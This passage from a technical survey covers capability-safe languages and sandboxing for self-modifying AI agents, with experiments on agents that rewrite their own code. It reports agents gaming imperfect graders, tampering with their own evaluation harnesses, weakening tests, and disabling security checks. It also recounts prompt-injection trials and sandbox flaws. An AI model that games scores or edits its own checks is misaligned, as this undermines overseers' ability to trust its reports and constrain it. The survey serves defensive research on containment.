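```python
def write_report(tasks, folder):
    text = summarise(tasks)
    folder.save("report.txt", text)
```

The host passes in `folder`, an object that writes only inside the workspace. The host checks the function by going through its names. `tasks` is plain data, `text` is a local variable, and `summarise` is a function that holds no references to anything outside. The function can therefore affect the outside world only through `folder`, so it keeps R2.

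If the agent adds the line `save(text, "/shared/report")`, the compiler rejects it because nothing called `save` is in scope. The check therefore doesn't need a list of forbidden functions. The agent can't get around it by building code from strings, as long as the language evaluates a string with only the names that the program already has. The same check would not confine an agent in real Python, where any code can import modules and open files (ambient authority) and can use reflection to reach objects it was never handed.

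The model also addresses the weakness in trusted libraries that undermined pysandbox and Java's Security Manager. A library function without ambient authority can open a file only if it receives a reference to that file or its folder, so untrusted code can't use the function to gain access that nobody granted.

R2 still needs a run-time test because the agent may compute a file name as it runs. The check on names ensures that every write goes through `folder`, and `folder` tests the path of each write. In Schneider's terms, `folder` is a monitor that the program can neither bypass nor alter.

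### A capability-safe subset of Java

Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, cut Java down to a language of this kind. Every Joe-E program is also a Java program, so programmers can keep their usual compilers. A verifier reads each source file separately and reports any violation, without changing the code. The main restrictions are these:

- Programs can't define native methods, which run machine code outside Java's rules.
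- They can't use reflection to reach the private parts of objects.
- Global variables can hold only data that never changes.
- Programs can use only those parts of Java's library that grant no power without a capability.
- Error objects can't contain capabilities.

The first two restrictions make it practical to review code piece by piece. For example, a program might have a log that other code may add entries to but must never delete from. The log class keeps its text in a private variable and offers one method, which appends a line. In Joe-E, a reviewer can confirm that other code cannot delete entries by reading only the log class, whereas in ordinary Java they would have to read the whole program, because reflection or a native method anywhere in it could access the private text.

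The rule about errors prevents a less obvious leak. A component might lend a secret reference to a helper, which then fails and includes the reference in its error report. If that report reaches the component's caller, the caller gains the secret reference. Joe-E also prevents programs from catching serious errors, such as running out of memory, because an attacker could otherwise cause one while an object was half updated and then exploit the object's inconsistent state.

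Mettler and colleagues illustrate such restrictions with an untrusted plug-in that decodes images. The plug-in receives bytes and returns bytes, and the verifier confirms that neither it nor anything it refers to ever changes. A malicious plug-in can return the wrong picture, but it can't send the image anywhere or keep it until the next call. Lampson's check on ALGOL procedures established the same kind of property, also by ruling out variables that persist between calls.

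Adapting Java's library was the hardest part of building Joe-E. A reference to a folder should give access only to that folder and its contents, but Java's file objects have a method that returns the parent folder, so a program could start from any file and reach the whole disk. Joe-E hides this method and many others, and provides safe wrappers where programs would otherwise lose important functionality. The work is slow, and a single mistake can make the whole check unsound. Mettler and colleagues call the process "a substantial weakness in our approach". A security review of E, an earlier capability language, found several methods that its designers had allowed by accident.

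Joe-E's designers didn't try to make existing Java programs safe, since few would pass the verifier, but they did adapt an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines. They also used Joe-E for most of Waterken, a server that runs web applications that must be protected from one another. Waterken contains about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of unrestricted Java, which reviewers have to trust as they would any Java program. The verifier is still available as an Eclipse plug-in from the project's *Joe-E* page.

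### Capability subsets of JavaScript

JavaScript was a harder starting point. Web pages often include advertisements and small applications from other companies, and by default this code can do anything the page can do. The language also converts values from one type to another without warning, and all code on a page shares the same built-in objects.

Yahoo's ADsafe, by Douglas Crockford, combined a static checker with a library. The checker, JSLint, rejected risky constructs, including field names on a forbidden list. The library, about 1,800 lines long, gave untrusted code wrapped versions of page elements instead of the real ones. Facebook's FBJS and Google's Caja had broadly similar designs, and the vm2 library later relied on wrapping too.

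Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), found three holes in ADsafe by examining what authority each operation gives the code that uses it. One library function could return the page's global object. Another accepted an object that appeared to be harmless text when ADsafe tested it but became something else when ADsafe used it. The third returned page elements without their wrappers. Crockford quickly fixed all three. In FBJS, applications could modify built-in functions that the whole page shared, which let two applications communicate and let a malicious one take over the page.

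Maffeis and colleagues also defined isolation mathematically. Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of reads and writes that two components perform. Then:

A₁ can influence A₂ ⇔ for some memory location p, A₁ writes p and A₂ reads p

Two components are isolated if neither can influence the other and neither touches the web page's protected data. A language can guarantee isolation if it obeys two principles. First, code can gain new access only through access it already has. Second, its authority never exceeds what it started with, what others gave it and what it created. Maffeis and colleagues proved that every capability-safe language in their framework obeys both principles, and that a subset of JavaScript based on Caja is capability safe. Their proofs cover components that run one after another, and they use a mathematical model of the language, so they don't rule out bugs in Caja's code.

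Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues, in *ADsafety* (2011), worked on the real code instead. They described every value that an untrusted program could hold with a single type, and used a type checker to test whether ADsafe's library handled all such values safely. The check took 20 seconds and exposed several bugs in the production system:

- JSLint missed some forbidden field names when they appeared in quotation marks, so untrusted code could imitate one of the library's internal objects and obtain a real page element.
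- Many library functions assumed that they would receive text and didn't test for it. The repair added a test to 18 functions.
- One function let code read a field that led to a shared built-in object.

Crockford acknowledged that a malicious program had passed JSLint. He fixed the bugs but withdrew the claim that two untrusted programs on a page can't communicate, because both could still leave messages on shared built-in objects. *Typed-based verification of Web sandboxes* (Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi, 2014) completed a proof of ADsafe's remaining safety claims after the repairs.

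So even a small system that an expert has designed around capabilities can have serious holes. Most of the errors were in the wrappers and in the list of forbidden fields. ADsafe needed that list because JavaScript did not keep fields private, and the list is unnecessary in a language that does.

Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) specified Caja, a more complete object-capability language that used both a static verifier and run-time checks. Google used it, among other things, to let people add scripts to Google Docs. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool* reports flaws that exposed Google's own sites to hostile scripts. Reid's *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (2019) describes another flaw. Caja renamed forbidden HTML elements, which could change how a browser interpreted the text inside them and let unfiltered HTML through. The fault was in Caja's handling of HTML,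 not in its rules about references, but it still exposed the host page. Google archived the project on 31 January 2021 and stopped issuing security patches.

The work continued outside Google as Secure ECMAScript and Hardened JavaScript. According to *Google Caja*, a page by one of Caja's developers, the company Agoric funds the work for use in blockchain contracts. Hardened JavaScript freezes the shared built-in objects before untrusted code runs, so programs can't leave messages on them. An early project page, *es lab*, describes how the host can put a revocable wrapper around everything it gives to a piece of code and later cut all the connections at once. A host could use this to cut off each old version of a self-modifying agent when it installs the next.

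### Scala types that track capabilities

The languages above control which code receives a reference, but their types don't show which references a function has kept for later. Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking that records this. *LACUNA*, from the Swiss university EPFL, applies it to code that a language model writes while the program is running.

The programmer marks a place in the program with `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in plain language and `T` is the type of result the program needs. When execution gets there, the model writes Scala code for the task, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had typed it there. The code can use only the names in scope at that point. If the compiler rejects the code, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

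A rejected snippet has no effect. In one example, the model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. It writes a correct subtraction, followed by a line that returns text. Python would do the subtraction before detecting the mistake, but here the whole snippet is rejected and the balance stays at 100.

Capture checking adds a list of capabilities to the type of each value. A function that turns text into text and uses no capabilities has the type `String -> String`. If it uses a file-access capability called `io`, its type is `String ->{io} String`. In a slightly simplified version of LACUNA's file-reader example, the function `withIO` creates `io` and lets a block of code use it only until the block ends.

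```scala
withIO[String] { io =>
  agent("read notes.txt using io")
}

withIO[String => String] { io =>
  agent("return a file reader using io")
}
```

For the first request, the model writes `readFile(io, "notes.txt")`. The compiler accepts this because the result is plain text, which holds no capability. For the second, the model writes a function that reads any file by name. That function would keep `io` after the block ended, so the compiler rejects it. A host could use this check to lend an agent a permission for one task and know that no later version of the agent still holds it.

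Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use the same feature to protect secrets. Their system, TACIT, puts confidential text in a container called `Classified`. Code can process the text only by giving the container a function that uses no capabilities:

```scala
secret.map(text => text.length)
secret.map(text => { log.write(text); text })
```

The compiler accepts the first line but rejects the second because the function in the second line uses `log`. The results also stay in a container. If the agent prints a result, the user sees the contents on the terminal, but the agent's model receives only asterisks. To summarise a confidential document, the agent can send it to a trusted local model, which returns the summary in another container.

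Under TACIT's rule, code that handles a secret can't affect anything else. Like Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading files, this is stricter than secrecy requires, because it also forbids harmless programs, such as one that writes "done" to a log while it processes the secret. An ordinary operating-system sandbox would miss many of the leaks that TACIT prevents, because it may permit both reading the secret file and contacting the model's provider.

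### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat capture checking. Reflection can reach parts of a program without the compiler detecting it, and any code can start an external process, which runs outside the language. Scala's safe mode blocks both. It also forbids unchecked type conversions and annotations that switch off warnings, and it allows code to use global objects and library functions only if they are also safe. Without safe mode, *LACUNA* advises treating the model's code as ordinary untrusted code.

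Part of safe mode is a denylist of language features that could hide a capability. But the language's designers write this list once, for a compiler they know thoroughly, and it doesn't have to cover every way of writing a file. A new Scala feature could still make the list incomplete, as new-style classes did to Python's rexec. The core of capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say it would take a further argument to show that safe mode delivers the promised guarantees.

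LACUNA's developers tested the combination with about 400 cases, each pairing a program with a snippet that the compiler should either accept or reject. All gave the expected result. This is good evidence that the implementation handles common mistakes, but little evidence of whether it would stop an agent that searches for an unusual one.

### Whether agents can work this way

Both teams compared agents that write typed Scala with agents that call tools in the usual way. The customer-service tests come from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. SWE-bench Lite consists of real software bugs for the agent to fix.

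| Source | Test | Model | Usual tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odersky and colleagues | Airline service | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| Odersky and colleagues | Airline service | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Odersky and colleagues | Retail service | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| Odersky and colleagues | Retail service | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Odersky and colleagues | SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |
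| *LACUNA* | Four service areas | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| *LACUNA* | Four service areas | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

TACIT barely reduced agents' performance and sometimes improved it slightly. LACUNA's agents scored 76.0%, which is 14 percentage points below ordinary tool calling. That is a large gap, though *LACUNA* describes the result as "on par". One likely reason for the gap is that LACUNA's models wrote more invalid code. In TACIT's customer-service tests, between 0.3% and 7.9% of snippets needed another attempt. In LACUNA's retail tests, the compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's code. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rejection rate ranged from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecoms. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, DeepSeek's rejection rate was 8.6%, and two-thirds of the questions needed no retry.

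LACUNA's developers chose small, cheap models. Stronger models would probably write valid Scala more often, so the check would reject less of their code. A weak model makes the agent less useful, but code that the compiler rejects still doesn't run.

The teams also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. Odersky and colleagues built a project containing secret files and ran 131 trials each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Most trials used hidden instructions, and in some the user asked for the secrets directly. Neither model leaked any secrets when they were kept in `Classified` containers. Without the containers, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. The containers didn't make the agents less useful. Claude completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with them. Without them it completed 83.3%, partly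 because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

Both systems also faced the attacks in AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini as the models. One attack out of 1,926 succeeded against TACIT and eight out of 1,898 against LACUNA. The success against TACIT was arguably a scoring error, because the agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, though it also quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another. Neither comparison includes the same models without a defence, so the counts don't show how many attacks the type systems stopped and how many the models would have ignored anyway.

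LACUNA's failures fit a limit that its developers acknowledge. The compiler confines code to the capabilities in scope, but it can't check whether the agent is using a capability for the user's purpose or an attacker's. If an agent may send email, a hidden instruction can still cause it to send the wrong email. The protection depends on how narrowly the programmer sets the scope.

### Whether rights can leak as the code changes

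Whoever sets up a host has to choose which references it hands out at the start and work out where they could end up after many self-edits. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied the general form of this problem in 1976. They described a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and a set of rights in each cell. A fixed list of commands can change the table, such as "if A owns a file, A may give B the right to read it". They asked whether any series of commands could put a given right in a cell where it doesn't belong.

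They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every such system. The proof turns the table into a computer. Each row stands for one cell of a Turing machine's tape, the rights in the table record the symbols and the machine's state, and the commands carry out the machine's steps. Then:

the right that stands for the final state appears ⇔ the machine reaches its final state

Deciding whether the right can leak would therefore solve the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, no method can work for all systems, but it may still be possible to find the answer for a particular one. This result depends on letting the designer choose any commands.

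Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder fixed the commands in advance and got a much better result, also in 1976. In their take-grant model, permissions form a network of nodes and arrows. A node with the "take" right over another can copy any right that the other holds. A node with the "grant" right can give the other any right of its own. Nodes can also create new nodes and give up rights. If every node can act, the answer is simple:

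x can gain a right over y ⇔ x is connected to some node that already has it

Here "connected" means joined by a chain of take and grant arrows, whichever way they point. The direction doesn't matter because nodes can cooperate. Suppose A can take rights from B, and A can read a file but B can't. B creates a new node N, with take and grant rights over it. A takes the grant right over N from B and uses it to give N the right to read the file, and B takes that right from N. An algorithm can test for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the network. Passive nodes such as files complicate the condition, but the test still takes linear time.

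Object references behave similarly. Code that holds a reference to an object can pass it other references in a call and receive some in return. The take-grant result assumes that each node may do anything the rules allow, so it applies no matter what code the node runs, even after any number of self-edits. An agent can't gain access to a resource by editing itself if it has no connection to that resource. The host needs to repeat the analysis only when something outside the agent adds a new connection.

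Used alone, this test is too strict for R2. The agent holds `folder`, and `folder` must hold some reference to the disk, so the agent is connected to the whole disk. Mettler and colleagues make the same point about tracing references in Joe-E, and refine the result by reading the classes along the path. A reviewer who reads the code of `folder` can confirm that it never passes on its reference to the disk. That conclusion holds only while the code of `folder` is unchanged, so the agent must not be able to edit that code.

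*LACUNA* lets an agent edit itself by replacing one of its skills with a new function of the same name and type. Later calls run the new function, which can still use only what is in scope. The developers present this as a design and didn't test it over many rounds of self-improvement.

### What remains outside the check

Capabilities limit access to data and resources, but not the use of time or memory. Mettler and colleagues chose not to restrict how much untrusted code may compute, and LACUNA relies on time limits and a cap on how deeply agent calls can nest. The type system therefore does not help guarantee R4 (the new version eventually finishes every task).

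Covert channels also remain. Odersky and colleagues point out that a function inside a `Classified` container could run longer if the secret has a certain property. Code outside could then learn something about the secret from the delay, even though the function used no capabilities.

R3 (the new version behaves as it would if the held-out tests did not exist) is partly achievable, because a host can withhold every reference to the test files. Like hiding the files, this doesn't remove what the model learned about the tests in training.

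External programs are a bigger gap for coding agents. TACIT can limit an agent to a list of commands, but Scala's rules don't apply to what a command does once it is running. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding an operating-system sandbox where security is critical. An agent that has to run arbitrary tests and build scripts would depend mostly on the sandbox for confinement.

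The trusted base is also large. It includes the Scala compiler, the capability library and the runtime that executes the program, such as Java's. Library authors can mark a module as safe when the compiler can't confirm that it is, and the host then has to trust their judgement.

Adapting libraries takes less work than it did for Joe-E, because the host can give an agent a small set of tools instead of a whole standard library. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines, and describing the tools for each customer-service area took a few hundred more. But TACIT checks only the snippets an agent submits to it. The agent's harness can be in any language, and a self-edit to a Python harness would never pass through the Scala compiler. To confine a self-modifying agent this way, the editable part of the harness would have to be in the checked language.

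## Experiments with agents that edit their own code

The best-known self-modifying agents rewrite ordinary Python. Their developers rely mainly on containers and on keeping the grading code where the agent can't change it. Some of the unwanted self-edits recorded in these experiments contain nothing that a sensible list of banned constructs would include.

### What each agent may edit

Eric Zelikman and three co-authors published an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023. STOP used a language model to improve programs, including the scaffolding program that called the model. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) credits Zelikman's team with systematically searching STOP's records for attempts to get around its limits. Ganesan's own project did not include such a search.

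The Self-Improving Coding Agent (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) both solved coding problems and edited its own code. It started with basic file-editing tools and improved its own performance, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mendel Gödel Machine*.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) appeared the same year and uses tests in place of the original Gödel machine's proofs. It keeps an archive of agent versions. In each round, a fixed program picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen version reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting version attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Useful self-edits included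 a more precise file editor and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best.

In the DGM, a procedure written by people turns test results into an instruction for the next self-edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the program that the agent can edit. Some versions then wrote a performance tracker and a persistent memory. Improvements of this kind carried over to a new subject, grading olympiad mathematics. In 50 rounds, the evolved editing procedures produced agents that scored 0.630 higher than the starting agents, while the original procedure typically achieved no gain. A self-written performance tracker helps the agent plan its edits, but a host shouldn't use it to choose between versions, because the agent can rewrite the scores it contains.

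The Mendel Gödel Machine gives the agent more evidence before each self-edit. The agent may look at one failed task, its own runs on several tasks, or how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changes to the harness alone raised the score on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, from 50.8% to 93.3%. When the agent learns from another lineage, it identifies a useful habit in the other agent's record and writes its own version rather than copying code. A harmful shortcut could presumably spread the same way, and the two versions might have little text in common for a check to match.

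Ganesan's Infinity Machine works on research problems whose answers a program can check. It separates a genome that the agent may edit from a kernel that it may not. The table compares the Infinity Machine with the DGM and the DGM's two successors. The entry for the Mendel Gödel Machine's sandbox comes from Shah and Kathrotia's survey.

| System | The agent may edit | Outside its reach | What enforces this | What happened |
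|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own Python code, including tools and workflow | The archive and the choice of which version to edit next | Isolated sandboxes with time limits and limited network access | SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%; one published case of gaming the score |
| Hyperagents | The whole agent, including the procedure that proposes edits | Scoring, test tasks and the choice of which version to edit next | Docker containers with a restricted workspace and no general network access | Score on reviewing papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, partly by fixing the output format |
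| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own source code | The archive and the rules for choosing agents and tasks | Isolated sandboxes | Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3% |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, memory and the procedure that proposes edits | Graders, private test data, archive, budget and edit policy | Fresh containers, and a kernel that checks every edit | The kernel rejected the only self-edit it graded |

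The restricted workspace enforces R2 (the new version never writes outside its workspace), and time limits are used in place of R4 (the new version eventually finishes every task). Withholding the test tasks prevents one way of breaking R3 (the new version behaves as it would if the held-out tests did not exist), but *Hyperagents* acknowledges that an agent can still game the scores it trains on. Neither paper's main safety discussion mentions a check on the text of self-edits.

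Some of these boundaries are less firm than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they restricted the DGM's self-improvement to the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses", which would let the agent edit part of its own grading. Hyperagents kept scoring and selection fixed, partly for safety, but describes letting agents edit both as a promising next step and has already tried letting them edit selection.

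### The Infinity Machine's kernel

Ganesan places a component in the genome if the agent might have a legitimate reason to change it, and in the kernel if changing it would let the agent alter its own grade.

Each agent works in a fresh container with a read-only root file system and, by default, no network access. The host never mounts the kernel's code, the graders, the private test data or any credentials in these containers, so the agent can't open them by any path and the host doesn't have to rely on a rule forbidding it. The kernel grades each solution in a separate container. It also records tool calls itself, so an agent can't change the record by misreporting what it ran.

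A self-edit goes through four steps:

1. A meta agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, studies the records of recent runs. It proposes one edit and states the evidence for it, the cause of the problem and the failures it expects the edit to fix.
2. The kernel confirms that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and that every kernel file is still identical byte for byte.
3. The kernel tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. The score on either set may fall by at most 0.03, and the cost may be at most 1.5 times the old version's.
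4. If the score has risen by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for human review instead of activating it.

The second step statically checks R1 (the edit changes only files in the agent's own folder), where the folder is the genome. The containers, rather than this check, limit what the new code does.

The fourth step treats an unusually large gain as a possible sign of a problem with the edit or the grader. This is sensible, but it catches only sudden jumps. An edit that gained 0.2 by exploiting a grader would stay below the threshold, and so would a second edit that gained another 0.2.

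So far the kernel has graded only one self-edit in full. The edit added four pieces of advice that the system had drawn from the notes of 16 earlier runs, such as to test a restricted search for a minute before spending the budget on it. The score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the kernel rejected the edit because the new version cost 2.02 times as much as the old one. All of the Infinity Machine's discoveries therefore came from its original genome, and Ganesan says there is no evidence yet that it improves itself on these problems. The gate has also never been tested on a harmful self-edit.

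The Infinity Machine's agents gamed their imperfect graders four times while solving research problems. In one case, they exploited a loose rule for counting a model's parameters. In another, a partial-credit formula ranked an unconfirmed result above a confirmed one. In the other two, successive versions of a referee for planet searches gave credit for implausible signals. Ganesan recorded 104 runs in which an agent tried to improve on an existing solution. In eight of the 39 runs that succeeded, the gain came wholly or partly from a grader that Ganesan later had to fix.

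Two of the private test splits, whose scores the agents never saw, were exploitable for a full iteration before Ganesan fixed them. An agent can't change a grader that is out of its reach, but the grader can still be incorrect. In a later run, an agent wrote a grader that ranked solutions in the wrong order. Automatic calibration, a hostile audit by another agent and an independent check of the final result all failed to detect the error.

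In two of the four gaming cases, the agents described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Reading those reports is an easy way to find problems, but it depends on the agent reporting honestly.

### Unwanted self-edits in other systems

The DGM and Hyperagents papers give little information about how often their agents made unwanted edits. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents. In a separate experiment, they asked the DGM to stop its model from falsely claiming to have used tools. They describe an agent that raised its score without solving the problem. This gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the scoring functions, but the paper gives no rate.

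In an outside audit, Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, check every iteration in the released records of several systems for harness tampering. The model flagged at least one case in 63.1% of the DGM's iterations and 73.6% of Hyperagents'.

These figures are high partly because the definition of tampering is broad. An edit counts if it breaks any of seven obligations, such as that a record must match the event it describes or that an action must stay within its permitted access. The edit doesn't have to improve the agent's score or be meant to deceive, so an accidental bug in a logging function could count.

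The auditor also makes mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' tests with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the honest ones. An iteration can contain many edits, so false alarms add up. If an iteration had ten honest edits and each had an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%

The real effect is probably smaller, because Wang and colleagues designed the honest edits to resemble tampering. However, the auditor missed a quarter of the planted cases. The audit is good evidence that unwanted edits occur regularly, but its rates could be much too high or much too low.

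Many of the flagged edits persisted in later versions. By the end of the runs, the best Hyperagents version had inherited an average of 5.2 findings from its ancestors, and the best DGM version had inherited 3.5. Some had entered in the first ten iterations and were still there after 80 or more. This fits Shah and Kathrotia's warning that selection amplifies shortcuts, although a harmless flaw could survive just as long.

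In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, even though the agents could not change the official scoring. An agent can put misleading measurements into its own code without affecting the score used for selection. The fixed scoring limited the damage, but later versions could still inherit the false measurements and rely on them.

### Harmful edits made of permitted constructs

Suppose an agent's harness includes a test that a budget adds up to within one cent, and the agent raises the tolerance to 50 dollars. The edit changes only a constant, so the syntax tree keeps the same shape. A denylist has nothing to match, and an allowlist that accepted the old test would accept the new one. Whether the edit is harmful depends on the test's purpose, which isn't written in the code.

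Dropping a security setting can be even harder to detect. A self-edit that deletes the line turning on a protection adds no new construct, so a check that examines only what is present may rate the remaining program as simpler and safer. In the 2026 experiment with poisoned training tasks that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the agent's rules switched off security checks, including the verification of secure web connections.

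A host can't simply forbid changes to tests, because useful self-edits often require them. In one published DGM edit, the agent added line-by-line editing to its file tool and rewrote some of the tool's tests to match. A check based only on which files changed couldn't distinguish this edit from one that weakened those tests.

The host could instead require certain lines to stay. Native Client's extension for self-modifying programs similarly rejects any edit that changes an existing guard. This works because guards have a fixed, recognisable form and every one is known to matter. In an agent's harness, somebody would have to identify every important test and setting in advance, and it would then usually be simpler to move the files that contain them out of the agent's reach.

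The planted edits in Wang and colleagues' study come closest to measuring how well surface screening works. Their classifier based on word features and the language model GPT 5.6 Sol wrongly flagged similar shares of honest edits, 9.5% and 9.3%. But the classifier found only 31.3% of the tampering edits, while GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7%. Judging edits by their purpose can therefore catch many cases that word features miss. GPT 5.6 Sol still missed about one in eight tampering edits, which is too many for a firm limit on an agent that can keep trying.

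### Recommended boundaries

In their survey, Shah and Kathrotia recommend limits that don't depend on recognising a harmful edit. The first is an isolated evaluator. The host keeps grading scripts, test suites and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox, and only appends to the logs. They consider this a firm barrier to direct tampering because the operating system enforces it.

Another is that no self-edit may gain privileges. A new version must never have broader access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. If Aₙ is the set of things that version n may do, then:

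Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ for every n ⇒ Aₙ ⊆ A₀ for every n

Under this rule, however many edits the agent makes, its access never exceeds what people gave the first version. The host has to enforce the rule from outside the agent. The rule doesn't stop the agent from misusing its original access, A₀, so A₀ should be small.

If people tighten the rules during an experiment, archived versions of the agent keep the scores they earned under the looser rules, so an unsafe version may go on being selected. Shah and Kathrotia recommend testing archived versions again after such a change. The host should also apply the new limits to every version it runs, because otherwise a descendant of an old version could have all the access its parent had.

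Saved memories and learned rules are harder to protect because a useful agent must be able to write them. The survey advises treating them as untrusted input and recording where each came from. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that these records of origin mainly help detect problems rather than prevent them, so they also want strict run-time permissions.

### An allowlist that nobody tested

In *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping*, Costa (2025) recommends syntactic allowlists for code that an agent adds to itself. Costa's agent, built for technical support at Adobe, can change its instructions, its notes on users' preferences and its tools after each session. Each change takes effect immediately, but the system keeps it only if users' average rating then rises by at least 0.05 stars and the rise is statistically significant. If a change fails, the agent gets one chance to repair it before the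 system restores the earlier version.

This gate measures whether users like the result, so a tool that breaks a rule without users noticing could still get high ratings. Even a tool that the gate later rejects will already have run in real sessions.

To make generated tools safer, the prototype scanned their code for a list of dangerous strings and ran each tool in its own folder. For production systems, Costa recommends parsing the code into a syntax tree and allowing only listed modules, such as those for mathematics and the JSON data format. The check would also block run-time evaluation and file access except through a few approved functions. Costa also suggests allowing edits to the instructions only within sections that people have marked in advance, which, like R1, is a structural rule that a check can decide exactly.

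Costa's evaluation covers one engineer's work on support tickets, where Costa reports four to five times as many tickets per hour. This is evidence about the agent's usefulness, but Costa did not test the allowlist, and the evaluation doesn't measure how many dangerous tools the denylist stops or how many good ones it rejects.

The proposal is reasonable for small tools that only do calculations on data they receive. Elasticsearch's Painless scripts work under similar restrictions. But Costa's tools are in Python, where permitted modules have repeatedly given code access to forbidden ones, as in the smolagents interpreter. Costa also recommends running the tools in containers without network access, and the containers would therefore probably do more to enforce limits than the allowlist.

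### Gaps in the evidence

The experiments are small, partly because they take a long time to run. A single DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The Hyperagents team repeated its transfer experiments five times, which is enough to detect a large gain in performance but not a rare violation. Ganesan worked alone, used one model for all the problem-solving agents, and did not repeat any runs under the same conditions.

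Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but notes that this is not a measured rate because nobody searched the records systematically. Even if a thorough search of all 104 runs found no attempts, the true rate would remain quite uncertain. If each run had an independent 2.8% chance of an attempt, the chance of seeing none in 104 runs would still be 5%. At that rate, a self-improvement process of 100 rounds would have a 94% chance of at least one attempt.

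The agents were also mostly cooperative. Their developers asked them to raise scores on ordinary tasks, and getting around a limit was rarely the easiest way to do that. Zhang and colleagues attribute the DGM's safety partly to the limitations of the models available at the time. The DGM edited itself with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger agent would act under the same limits.

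None of these experiments compares syntactic checks directly with isolation. To do that, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with a syntactic check, with a container and with both, then count the violations and the good edits that each safeguard blocked. Without any new runs, they could estimate how many useful edits a proposed allowlist would have rejected by applying it to the full records of agents' self-edits that the DGM and Hyperagents teams promised or released. The records can't show how many harmful edits would get through, because those agents had no such check to get past.
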